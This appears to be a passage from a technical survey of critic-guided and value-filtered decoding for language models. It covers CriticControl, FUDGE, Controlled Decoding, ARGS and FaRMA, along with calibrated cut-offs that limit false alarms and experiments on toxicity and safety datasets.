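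The developer should choose the rule and cut-off before the test, using separate problems with a similar mix of difficulty. For the Skywork models, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report that, with that cut-off, the 7-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions on GSM8K and 58% on Omni-MATH. Some of its apparent weakness on hard problems may therefore come from an unsuitable cut-off.

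An evaluation should report F1 for comparison with ProcessBench, along with the two accuracies it combines, because a developer may care much more about false alarms than about missed errors. The distance between the flagged step and the first wrong step also matters. A flag one step late may be good enough for a human reviewer, but restarting generation from that point would keep the mistake.

Detectors should be compared with simple baselines. Errors on ProcessBench often come early, so a detector could gain accuracy just by favouring early steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that, on flawed solutions, the best guess based on position alone was right 19.3% of the time on GSM8K and 22.5% on Omni-MATH. A prompted Qwen2.5-7B model reached 52.0% and 33.0%, so its advantage over position was 32.7 percentage points on GSM8K but only 10.5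 on Omni-MATH. Another useful baseline gives every step the score of the prompt. If it predicts failure as well as the detector does, the detector has mostly learned which problems are hard.

It helps to break results down by error position and problem difficulty. Accuracy on early errors should be reported separately because scores tend to be less reliable far from the final answer. The base model's success rate over several attempts is a practical measure of a problem's difficulty. Each group needs enough data, however. With 200 flawed solutions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Splitting the solutions into four equal groups doubles the standard error for each group to about 7 points, so a ten-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance.

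## Reweighting the next token with a critic

A value model that can flag a bad token can also make the base model less likely to generate it. In critic-guided decoding, the value model scores several candidates for the next token, and the decoder raises the probabilities of the high-scoring ones before selecting one. The main design choices are what the score should estimate, how many tokens to score, and how to turn scores into new probabilities.

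### How CriticControl works

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, presented a method called CriticControl. It takes its value model from actor-critic training, in which one network (the actor) writes text and another (the critic) learns to predict the reward. Usually both networks learn. CriticControl freezes the actor, a GPT-2 model, and trains only the critic:

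1. GPT-2 continues many prompts at a temperature of 2, which flattens its probabilities and makes the continuations more varied. The three steps in the running example would have probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
2. A reward model gives each finished text a score between 0 and 1, such as its relevance to a topic.
3. The critic predicts this score from every prefix, and temporal-difference learning corrects its predictions.

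CriticControl's loss squares a weighted sum of the temporal-difference errors (target minus prediction) at the current token and all later ones, with smaller weights for later errors. The critic would learn only from its next prediction if later errors had no weight. If they had full weight and there were no discount, the intermediate predictions would cancel, leaving the final reward minus the current value, so the target would be the same as when the outcome is copied to every prefix.

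To write text, CriticControl takes the ten most probable next tokens and multiplies each one's probability by

V(s followed by a) / V(s).

A token that raises the value from 0.4 to 0.6 becomes 1.5 times as probable, and one that lowers it to 0.1 becomes a quarter as probable. The decoder then samples from the new probabilities or picks the most probable token.

### Where the ratio comes from

The ratio follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The probability that the next token is a, given that the finished text succeeds, is

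P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

In the running example, the new probabilities are 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.33 for A, 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.36 = 0.42 for B, and 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.36 = 0.25 for C. These are the shares of A, B and C among the 36 successes in every 100 answers.

Applying the rule at every token multiplies the ratios together. Each value appears once above the line and once below it, so all of them cancel except the first and last. A complete text y therefore has the probability

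π(y | s) × R(y) / V(s).

Failures get a probability of zero. Successes become about 2.8 times (1/0.36) as probable, and their relative frequencies stay the same. With exact values, using the rule is equivalent to sampling from the base model conditioned on success.

This explains why the rule still picks A a third of the time. The chance of success would be 50% if guidance stopped after this step, but it is 100% if guidance continues to the end with exact values, because later guidance avoids the mistakes that usually follow A.

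A developer with an automatic check could get the same distribution by sampling whole answers until one passes, which would take 2.8 attempts on average here. Guidance saves more attempts when successes are rare, but the ratio is also most sensitive to critic errors then. If the true value is 0.01, overestimating a candidate's score by 0.01 can double its probability.

CriticControl also departs from the derivation in two ways. First, it trains its critic on text sampled at a temperature of 2, so the critic estimates the chances of success under more random sampling than the decoder uses. Second, it adjusts the probabilities of only ten tokens. Dividing by V(s) keeps these probabilities on the same scale as the rest. If the method adjusted every token, the division would cancel when the decoder rescaled the probabilities to sum to one.

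#### The earlier version, FUDGE

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) had already used the rule without the division. Its classifier reads a prefix and predicts whether the finished text will have some attribute. Yang and Klein trained it by giving every prefix the final label of its text, and applied it to the 200 most probable next tokens.

Their poetry test shows why the prediction has to concern the future. GPT-2 had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. In one case the line needed to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the guided model could have written "clear" at once, but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" landed on the tenth syllable. FUDGE met all the conditions for 44% of 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for plain GPT-2. (Shakespeare's own lines passed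 45% of the time, since the automatic check rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations.)

### What the GPT-2 experiments found

CriticControl's best-known result comes from a topic test, in which GPT-2 had to continue an unrelated opening with text about a subject such as space or politics. Human judges decided whether the text was on topic. Perplexity measures how well another language model predicts a text, and lower values mean the text is more predictable.

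| | Unguided GPT-2 medium | FUDGE | CriticControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged on topic | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Perplexity reported by Kim and colleagues | 14.06 | 69.08 | 17.19 |
| Perplexity reported by Yang and Klein | 37.1 | 40.7 | – |

The gap in perplexity, 17 against 69, is weak evidence because the two papers decoded text differently and used different language models to measure perplexity. Yang and Klein sampled from the ten most probable tokens, while CriticControl took the most probable token each time, with a penalty for repetition. Greedy decoding usually produces more predictable text, whatever the guidance. Relative to the baseline in its own paper, FUDGE raised perplexity by about 10% and CriticControl by about 22%.

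The success rates also come from different judges, because Kim and colleagues took FUDGE's 0.78 from Yang and Klein's earlier human evaluation. A direct comparison, in which judges saw both methods' texts for the same prompt, is more reliable. Judges favoured CriticControl on topic in 53% of comparisons and FUDGE in 32%, with 15% ties. For fluency, the figures were 46%, 34% and 20%. CriticControl therefore seems better, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests. Its success rate was 0.73 on topics absent from the critic's training.

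A test with film reviews suggests that automatic scores can overstate the effect of guidance. Guiding the model towards positive reviews raised the share that a classifier labelled positive from 57% to 90%, but human judges found the guided review more positive in 41% of comparisons and the unguided one more positive in 36%. The reward model and the evaluator were both DistilBERT classifiers fine-tuned on the same collection of reviews, so the critic may have learned what raises such classifiers' scores as well as what makes a review positive.

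For detoxification, Kim and colleagues used CriticControl to guide GPT-2 large on 10,000 harmless prompts and measured toxicity with a separate classifier. The toxicity rate was 0.081, compared with 0.520 for unguided GPT-2 and 0.128 for DExperts, which combines the base model with one model trained on toxic text and another on non-toxic text. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 17.0. The large reduction in toxicity is encouraging, but the baseline figures again came from earlier work. CriticControl's rate is based on 10,000 generated sentences, apparently one per prompt, so the comparison is fair only if the earlier figures counted toxic text in the same way.

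### Trading reward against change

The ratio rule needs scores that behave like probabilities. A preference score can be negative, and a negative ratio would make no sense. The rule also has no setting for the strength of guidance. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, addressed both problems by choosing new probabilities p that maximise

λ × Σ p(a) Q(s, a) − Σ p(a) log [p(a) / π(a | s)].

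The first sum is the expected reward if the base model writes everything after the next token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p equals the base model's probabilities and grows as p moves away from them. The strength λ sets how much divergence to accept for a given gain in reward.

To solve this, define new probabilities

p\*(a) = π(a | s) × exp[λ Q(s, a)] / Z,

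where Z makes them sum to one. Substituting π = p\* × Z / exp(λQ) into the objective cancels the Q-values and leaves

log Z − KL(p ‖ p\*).

Only the second term depends on p. It reaches its minimum of zero when p = p\*, so the best choice is to multiply each base probability by exp[λQ(s, a)]. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same form, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one.

With λ = 4, the multipliers in the running example are 2.2 for A, 7.4 for B and 36.6 for C. The new probabilities are about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. If the base model then finishes the text, the chance of success is 65%, up from 36%, and the KL divergence is 0.61. Always taking C would raise the chance of success to 90%, but with λ = 4 the penalty for its KL divergence of 2.3 would outweigh the gain over no guidance.

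The ratio rule doubles the probability of a token with a 2% chance of success relative to one with a 1% chance, while the exponential rule with λ = 4 raises it by only 4%. When the chances are 99% and 90%, the ratio rule raises the better token's relative probability by 10% and the exponential rule raises it by 43%. The exponential rule leaves some probability on a token that is certain to fail, whereas the ratio rule removes it, as a hard cut-off does.

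#### Why expected reward isn't enough for the whole answer

The derivation above assumes that guidance stops after one token, but Controlled Decoding applies the rule at every token. The ordinary Q-value is therefore the wrong score for balancing reward against change from the original model over the complete text.

For a complete text y, the same algebra gives the ideal probability π(y) × exp[λR(y)] / Z. Writing this text token by token requires adding up the weights of all completions that begin with each candidate:

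p(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × E[exp(λR) | s, a].

The average is over completions by the base model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) expresses it as a new Q-value:

Q_λ(s, a) = (1/λ) × log E[exp(λR) | s, a].

This is a log-average of exponentiated rewards. It is close to the ordinary average when λ is small and approaches the best possible reward as λ grows. For a right-or-wrong reward, the average inside the logarithm is 1 − Q + Q × exp(λ). With λ = 4, Q-values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become about 0.62, 0.83 and 0.97.

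A's score rises most because the model can recover from it with later guidance. After A, the fully guided model would succeed 93.2% of the time, but it would have to depart further from the base model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the value includes the penalties for these future departures. Here the penalties amount to 0.316, which leaves a value of about 0.62.

| Rule | A | B | C | Success if only this step is guided | Success if guidance continues with exact scores |
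|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 36% | 36% |
| Ratio | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 50% | 100% |
| Exponential, ordinary Q-values, λ = 4 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 65% | Depends on later tokens |
| Exponential, log-average Q-values, λ = 4 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 49% | 97% |

For a right-or-wrong reward, the last row converges to the ratio rule as λ grows, because its multiplier, 1 − Q + Q × exp(λ), becomes almost proportional to Q.

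The ordinary Q-value can also be higher for the wrong branch. In an example from *Q♯* (2025), the left branch gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets nothing. The ordinary Q-values are 0.1 for left and 0.05 for right, so Controlled Decoding with strong guidance always goes left. But a guided model that went right could then choose the path with a reward of 1.

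Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, which favors the second prefix, although the best answer begins with the first. They conclude that a value should reflect the best possible completion, regardless of what the base model would write.

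That conclusion goes too far when guidance is weak, because weak guidance may well fail to avoid the −6. By the log-average, the risky prefix is better than the safe 4 only when λ is above about 0.34. An imperfect critic is another reason to prefer the safe prefix, since it may not detect the turn towards −6 in time.

Log-averages are harder to estimate than ordinary averages. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that samples from the base model are enough, because the average is over that model's own completions. But when successes are rare, a small sample can miss them all. If each rollout has a 1% chance of success, eight rollouts contain no success 92% of the time, and the estimate is then zero at any strength.

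#### Controlled Decoding's main comparison

Mudgal and colleagues tested their method on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, against models trained with PPO, DPO and a related preference method called IPO. They compared how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the base model.

When the reward was reply length, token-level guidance gave a better trade-off than DPO and IPO. This is probably an easy case, because a decoder can lengthen a reply by making the end token less likely. For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-level guidance improved little on the trained models. Using the same scores to select blocks of text worked much better, though not as well as best-of-N.

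The weak result may be due to inaccurate value models. On pairs of complete replies, they picked the one that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the original reward model. If they are that unreliable on complete replies, they are probably worse at scoring single tokens. The comparison also measured divergence over complete texts, which favours the trained models because they directly optimise that trade-off.

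### Adding a reward to the token's score

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, skipped the value model and used an ordinary reward model. For each of the most probable tokens, their method adds the base model's score to a weighted reward:

score(a) = log π(a | s) + w × r(s followed by a).

Adding w × r to a log-probability is the same as multiplying the probability by exp(w × r), as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out. ARGS is therefore the exponential rule with a reward model's score in place of a Q-value. Its main version takes the token with the highest total, so a small change in w can switch the choice. With the running example's Q-values as rewards, it would pick A for w below about 2.3, B for w between about 2.3 and 2.7, and C above that.

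On a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The same reward model guided and graded the text, so this mostly shows that the search raised the score it was optimizing. GPT-4 rated the guided replies at least as good as greedy ones on 64.33% of 300 prompts, and at least as good as top-k samples on 54.33%. Both figures include ties, so the advantage over sampling may be close to zero. Raising w too far lowered even the average reward.

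ARGS has the weakness described earlier for reward models trained on complete answers. Their training does not constrain the scores they give prefixes. ARGS is still a common baseline, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) compares its method with it, using 25 candidates per token.

### Results on newer models

The clearest recent comparison of these scores is by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. They applied the exponential rule at every token to Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained one value model on copied outcomes, and a second so that only the *average* of its predictions over a text had to match the final reward. The table gives the average score from a separate reward model on 100 safety prompts and 100 general requests (higher is better).

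| Base model and prompts | No guidance | ARGS | Value model, copied outcomes | Value model, matched average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, safety | −6.47 | −3.51 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3, general | 1.81 | −9.57 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.2, safety | −21.17 | −17.34 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama 3.2, general | −17.96 | −18.05 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

ARGS made Qwen3 much worse on general requests, while both value models improved it. This supports training a scorer on prefixes, but the value models had an advantage because they learned from the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while ARGS used one the size of the base model. The evaluator also came from the same Skywork series as the model that supplied the training rewards, so the two may share some biases.

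The success of the second value model is harder to explain with the theory. Its loss allows one token's score to be too high if another's is too low, so its scores need not be expected rewards, and the derivation of the exponential rule no longer applies. Hu and colleagues found that the first value model gave nearly the same score to every token after the early ones. The second distinguished between tokens better and gave lower scores to deliberately damaged passages. For steering, distinguishing between candidate tokens can matter more than getting their average score right.

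They also found that the best trade-offs came from guiding only 20% to 80% of tokens, chosen by the entropy of the base model's probabilities, which is high when several continuations are plausible. Qwen3 base models guided at as few as 20% of tokens could match or beat the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions.

Skipping the other tokens probably does little harm. For example, if the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99, an alternative at 0.01 rises to only about 0.02 when its Q-value is 0.2 higher and λ = 4. Scoring both tokens would take extra computation and almost never change the choice.

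### The cost of scoring every candidate

A value model that scores prefixes has to evaluate each candidate token separately, so generating one token from k candidates takes one pass of the base model and k passes of the value model. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a reward model that processes text only from left to right, so it can store its calculations for the prefix and process only the new token for each candidate.

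Even with this saving, guided decoding with ten candidates and a critic as large as the base model takes about 11 times as much arithmetic as unguided decoding. With a critic a tenth of the size, it takes about twice as much. Generation time can increase by less than the arithmetic does, because hardware can process the candidates in parallel. Khanov and colleagues report 1.9 times the normal generation time for a 2.7-billion-parameter model with ten candidates, in experiments whose reward models had at most 350 million parameters.

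Rashid and colleagues (2025) avoid the separate passes with a method called FaRMA. Its reward model processes the prefix once and predicts Q(s, a) for every token a in the vocabulary, just as a language model outputs a probability for every token. It therefore doesn't have to compute V(s followed by a) for each candidate. The table shows their results on Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The times are totals for the 100 test posts, and the average rewards have standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19.

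| Method | Reward-model passes per summary | Time (minutes) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 2 | 0.98 |
| ARGS | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
| Prefix-trained reward model | 584 | 31 | 1.56 |
| Controlled Decoding | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| DPO | 0 | 2 | 2.08 |

FaRMA was about six times as fast as the other guided methods in the table and had a higher average reward. DPO did equally well and generated text at the base model's speed, but its training took three times as long as FaRMA's. For a model that will answer many requests of the same kind, the time saved during generation would soon exceed the extra training time. Guidance makes more sense when the reward changes often or the developer can't alter the base model.

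FaRMA's advantage in reward was less consistent elsewhere. On a dialogue task, it scored 1.80 and the prefix-trained reward model 1.63, with standard errors of almost 0.2. On general requests to a 7-billion-parameter model, the prefix-trained reward model scored higher, at −1.01 against −1.20, but took 50 minutes to FaRMA's 11. The count of 603 passes for Controlled Decoding also depends on the implementation, since Mudgal and colleagues describe calling their scorer once per token.

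The single pass gives the network less information, because it must judge each token's consequences without reading the text that contains it. FaRMA's training alternates between the usual preference loss on complete answers and a loss that pulls each prefix's score towards the highest score among all possible next tokens. As with Snell and colleagues' near-maxima, a token that the network overrates can then inflate the scores of earlier prefixes. FaRMA has no extra loss term to counter this, and relies on considering only the base model's most probable tokens when it generates text.

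*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores all the candidate tokens in one pass of a small language model, using its next-token log-probabilities as rewards. Developers can train this small model to guide a larger one that would be too expensive to retrain. A 7-billion-parameter guide would add about 10% to the arithmetic of a 70-billion-parameter base model, whereas a critic of the same size that scored ten candidates separately would double it.

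Reusing scores can also save time. *FastGuide* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. Guidance takes up most of their generation time, so *FastGuide* computes the guidance scores once for a group of tokens and reruns only the language model after each choice. The saved scores don't reflect tokens chosen after they were computed, so a larger group saves more time but makes the guidance less accurate.

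## Blocking low-value tokens and limiting false alarms

Reweighting changes the probabilities at nearly every token, even in answers that would have ended well without it. A decoder can interfere less by blocking only tokens that look too risky and otherwise leaving the base model's choices alone. But a token with a low chance of success sometimes leads to a good answer, so any useful cut-off will also change some answers that needed no correction.

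### Capping the probability of risky tokens

Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, gave each token a maximum probability. They call a prefix a dead end if an unwanted ending, such as toxic text, will follow with at least a stated probability. A toxic ending earns a reward of −1 and any other ending earns 0, so the Q-value, Q_D, is minus the chance of a toxic ending. The cap is

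π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

A token with a 40% chance of leading to toxic text can therefore have a probability of at most 0.6.

The cap alone does little to suppress risky tokens that are already unlikely. A token with a probability of 0.05 and a 90% chance of a toxic ending has a cap of 0.10, so the cap leaves its probability unchanged. Cao and colleagues also use a threshold ε, which lowers the cap to (1 + Q_D − ε) / (1 − ε) and removes any token whose chance of a clean ending is below ε. If failure is the unwanted ending in the running example, setting ε = 0.3 removes A and caps B at 0.29. After rescaling, B and C have probabilities of about 0.74 and 0.26.

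The value model was a GPT-2 small network, trained by temporal-difference learning on text a language model had already written. The test prompts were openings of sentences from the web, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations for toxicity. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 83.2% | 32.3% |
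| Cap, ε = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| Cap, ε = 0.3 | 36.9% | 9.5% |
| Cap, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Up to four whole continuations, keeping the first that passes a classifier | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Cap, ε = 0.4, plus the classifier | 4.6% | 0.6% |

On non-toxic prompts, the simple classifier did about as well as the strongest cap, but using it may require generating four continuations to get one. The two methods worked best together. Stronger caps made the text less natural. GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose from 17.5 to 17.6 at ε = 0.1 and to 21.6 at ε = 0.3.

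### Keeping only tokens above a cut-off

Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, replaces the cap with a simple test. The reward is 1 if the finished answer is safe and 0 otherwise. The decoder keeps a token only if its Q-value is at least c:

p(a) = π(a | s) / Z if Q(s, a) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. In the running example, c = 0.4 blocks A and leaves Z = 0.4, so the new probabilities are 0 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C.

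Among all distributions that avoid the blocked tokens, this one is closest to the base model, with a KL divergence of log(1/Z), or 0.92 here. If the base model then finishes the text, the chance of success is 60%. The exponential rule could reach the same 60% with a divergence of 0.44, because it directly optimises the trade-off between success and divergence. The filter's advantage is that it leaves the base model's distribution unchanged when every token passes.

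With exact values, the filtered model is at least as likely as the base model to end safely from any prefix it reaches. A prefix's value is an average over the values of its possible next tokens, so blocking the tokens with the lowest values can't reduce that average. The same argument applies at every later token.

Exact values also guarantee that at least one token will pass at each step after the first. The last accepted token's value is at least c and is a weighted average of the possible next tokens' values, so they can't all be below c. This doesn't apply to the first token, so if a prompt has a 30% chance of success and no first token raises it to 40%, a cut-off of 0.4 blocks every first token.

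The decoder draws one token from the base model and scores it. If the token fails, the decoder draws 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the highest-scoring one if none does. Most tokens therefore need only one score instead of one for each candidate.

### How many good answers the filter disturbs

A false alarm occurs when the value falls below the cut-off c at some point in an answer that the base model would have finished well. Exact values limit how often this can happen. Suppose the base model writes 1,000 answers to one prompt, its chance of success is p = 0.8, and c = 0.1.

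1. On average, 800 answers succeed and 200 fail.
2. Mark the first point, if any, at which each answer's value falls below 0.1. Fewer than 10% of the marked answers will succeed, because an exact value is the true chance of success.
3. The marked answers therefore include at most one success for every nine failures.
4. Only 200 answers fail in total, so at most 200/9, or about 22, of the marked answers can succeed. That is 2.8% of the 800 good answers.

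The same steps for any p and c give

share of good answers that ever dip below c ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

Einbinder and colleagues prove this using the martingale property. They divide the current odds of failure, (1 − V)/V, by the odds at the start. Among good answers, this ratio starts at 1 and stays the same on average. The ratio is never negative, so by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k.

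The same cut-off can cause many more false alarms on a hard prompt. With p = 0.4 and c = 0.1, 600 of 1,000 answers fail, and up to 67 of the 400 good ones, or 16.7%, may dip below the cut-off. To keep the limit at 5%, the cut-off would have to be 0.167 for the easier prompt and 0.032 for the harder one. If c is at least p, the formula gives 100% or more, which is not a useful limit.

An average over prompts can hide this difference. For an equal mix of the two prompts, the overall limit is 7.4%, but the limit for good answers to the hard prompt is more than twice that. A fairer rule would flag an answer when its odds of failure have grown by a fixed factor since the prompt. With exact values, a factor of 20 limits false alarms to 5% on every prompt.

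### Calibrating the cut-off on safe answers

This guarantee does not apply to learned values because step 2 no longer holds. If answers that the network scores at 0.1 succeed 30% of the time, the marked answers can include three successes for every seven failures. The limit for the easier prompt then rises from 2.8% to 10.7%. Long answers make the problem worse because they give the filter more chances to err.

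Einbinder and colleagues' value model separated safe answers from unsafe ones well, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. But its predictions differed from the observed rates by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the position in the answer.

To limit false alarms, the method sets the cut-off using held-out answers that the base model wrote and a judge labelled safe. It records the lowest score in each answer, then picks the highest cut-off that disturbs no more than a set number of these answers. With 860 safe answers and a target of α = 5%, that number is 42. The chance of disturbing a new safe answer is then at most 5%, however inaccurate the value model is. A poor value model leads to a lower cut-off, which reduces the safety benefit but keeps the 5% limit.

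The guarantee holds on average over prompts and calibration sets, so hard prompts can still have more false alarms. It also requires new answers to resemble the calibration answers, so a developer who changes the base model, the sampling temperature or the kind of prompt should calibrate again.

Correcting the scores isn't enough to keep false alarms within a target rate. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) rescaled scores to match observed success rates and flagged any run whose score fell below the target false-alarm rate, but false alarms still exceeded the target. Scores that are right on average at each step can still be wrong for the runs where they happen to dip. A cut-off of 0.4 also doesn't imply a false-alarm rate of 40%, as the formula above shows.

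Their own method sets the cut-off from successful held-out runs and gives a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability for the particular calibration set. With their settings, a 5% false-alarm limit would need at least 116 successful runs. They also replaced the latest score with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the whole sequence of scores is among failed and successful runs. The results below are for HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a 40% false-alarm limit.

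| Rule | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, cut-off 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score, calibrated cut-off | 12% | 36% |
| Likelihood ratio, calibrated cut-off | 31% | 78% |

Calibration restored control over false alarms, but it took a better score to catch most failures as well.

### Errors near the cut-off

If the value model's estimates are all within η of the true values, filtering can misjudge only tokens whose true values lie within η of the cut-off. With exponential reweighting, any error changes the probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues show that the same error bound keeps the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens, at or below tanh(λη/2).

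In the running example, the true values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so errors of up to 0.05 don't affect a filter with c = 0.4. Under the exponential rule with λ = 4, the same errors can move up to about 10 percentage points of probability. If errors can reach 0.12, the exponential rule can move up to about 24 points, but the filter may wrongly block B, which would move 75 points to C.

The filter's decision on a token therefore stays the same until the error reaches the token's distance from the cut-off, at which point the token can switch between accepted and blocked. When many values lie near the cut-off, even small errors can change most of the filter's decisions. These changes aren't always harmful. Blocking B raises the chance of success, and any token the filter accepts by mistake still has a true value of at least c − η.

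Einbinder and colleagues also compared the two rules' expected values in a simulation with 50 tokens, using errors that moved values towards the cut-off and sometimes across it. With errors of 0.05, the filter's expected value was 0.17 to 0.24 higher than the other rule's for four sets of base probabilities, but only 0.04 higher when the base model favoured tokens near the cut-off.

This comparison favours the filter from the start. The simulation sets the exponential rule's strength so that the *average* estimated value equals c, whereas the filter requires *every* token to reach c. In the running example with c = 0.4, the filter would lead 0.6 to 0.4 before any errors. The simulation is better evidence that crowding near the cut-off matters than that filtering is generally more robust.

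### What the safety experiments found

The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B as base models. The prompts came from the safety datasets HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each dataset, Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network on the base model's hidden states, using 16 or 24 sampled answers to each of 5,000 prompts. A Llama model labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and the researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 examples.

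The table shows how the results changed with the false-alarm limit, α. The standard error is about 1 to 3 percentage points for harmlessness and about 3.5 for helpfulness.

| α | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF | Unchanged, HH-RLHF | Harmless, BeaverTails | Helpful, BeaverTails | Unchanged, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | – | 100% | 86% | – | 100% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
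| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

The measured false-alarm rates closely followed the chosen limit, α, so calibration worked. But at α = 5%, the answers were no safer than the base model's. A clear improvement required α = 25% on HH-RLHF and a higher limit on BeaverTails, which means interfering with many answers that were already safe.

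Poor detection doesn't seem to be the main reason. At α = 5%, the filter changed about 17% of the HH-RLHF answers, and false alarms can account for only about 4 points of that. The other 13 points must come from the roughly 16% of answers that were originally unsafe, so the filter intervened in most unsafe answers without making them safe. A low cut-off also allows poor replacements. With c = 0.1, for example, the decoder could replace a token that had a 5% chance of a safe ending with one that had 15%.

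Individual answers can also get worse. In one sample, the base model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, but the filtered model began to describe one. The safety theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns averages and exact values.

The baselines were ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, a method that uses rejection sampling to approximate the exponential rule. All three used the filter's value model and changed every answer. The filter stayed much closer to the base model at similar levels of safety. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable or better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

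The same Llama model supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so the filter may have learned some of that model's mistakes. The helpfulness judge counted refusals of harmful requests as unhelpful, so part of the fall in helpfulness was intended.

In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to the value estimates. The filter scored higher on harmlessness than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but they ran Controlled Decoding at the weakest of its five settings, and the filter was already ahead without noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter was safer at every noise level but no less sensitive to noise. The largest amount of noise lowered its harmlessness from 93.5% to 87.5%, while Controlled Decoding stayed at 79.5%.

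### What to do after a flag

Replacing one token is the mildest response to a low score. A system can also rewrite a longer passage, go back to an earlier point, abandon the answer or pass the problem to someone else.

A system can also wait for a second low score before acting. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) counts a response as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row, so a single bad score can't stop an answer. Monitors can also stop a response too early. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), two safety monitors trained on token labels often stopped responses before the point where human annotators marked the start of unsafe content. With a value model, though, an early flag may correctly predict that unsafe content is coming.

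#### Resampling the passage

Resampling suits cases where the text before the flagged passage is sound. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) tests it on models that generate text in blocks. When a block scores below a threshold, the model generates four alternatives and keeps the highest-scoring block, which may be the original. Regenerating at every tested point succeeded in 70.2% of cases, compared with 65.8% for continuing. Each flag requires generating and scoring four extra blocks.

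The repair can be much smaller. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) uses 64 rollouts at each position to find tokens where the chance of success drops sharply. When the researchers removed such a token from a wrong solution and let the model continue, the model did better than when they kept the token. That many rollouts would take too much compute for normal use, but a value model might find some of the same tokens with far less.

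#### Going back

Going back further can remove a mistake made before the flag, but the system then has to rewrite the deleted text. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measures this extra generation on MATH-500, using a running alarm instead of a value model. The alarm went off in 22.6% of 1,500 runs. Rewriting raised total sampled tokens by only 5.1%, but the number of runs cut off at the length limit rose from 2 to 18. Runs without an alarm matched ordinary decoding exactly.

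On one set of 500 runs, the method got 56.2% right. A vote among five complete solutions got 70.0% but used 4.84 times as many tokens. Backtracking therefore uses relatively few tokens, but it doesn't replace a larger sampling budget.

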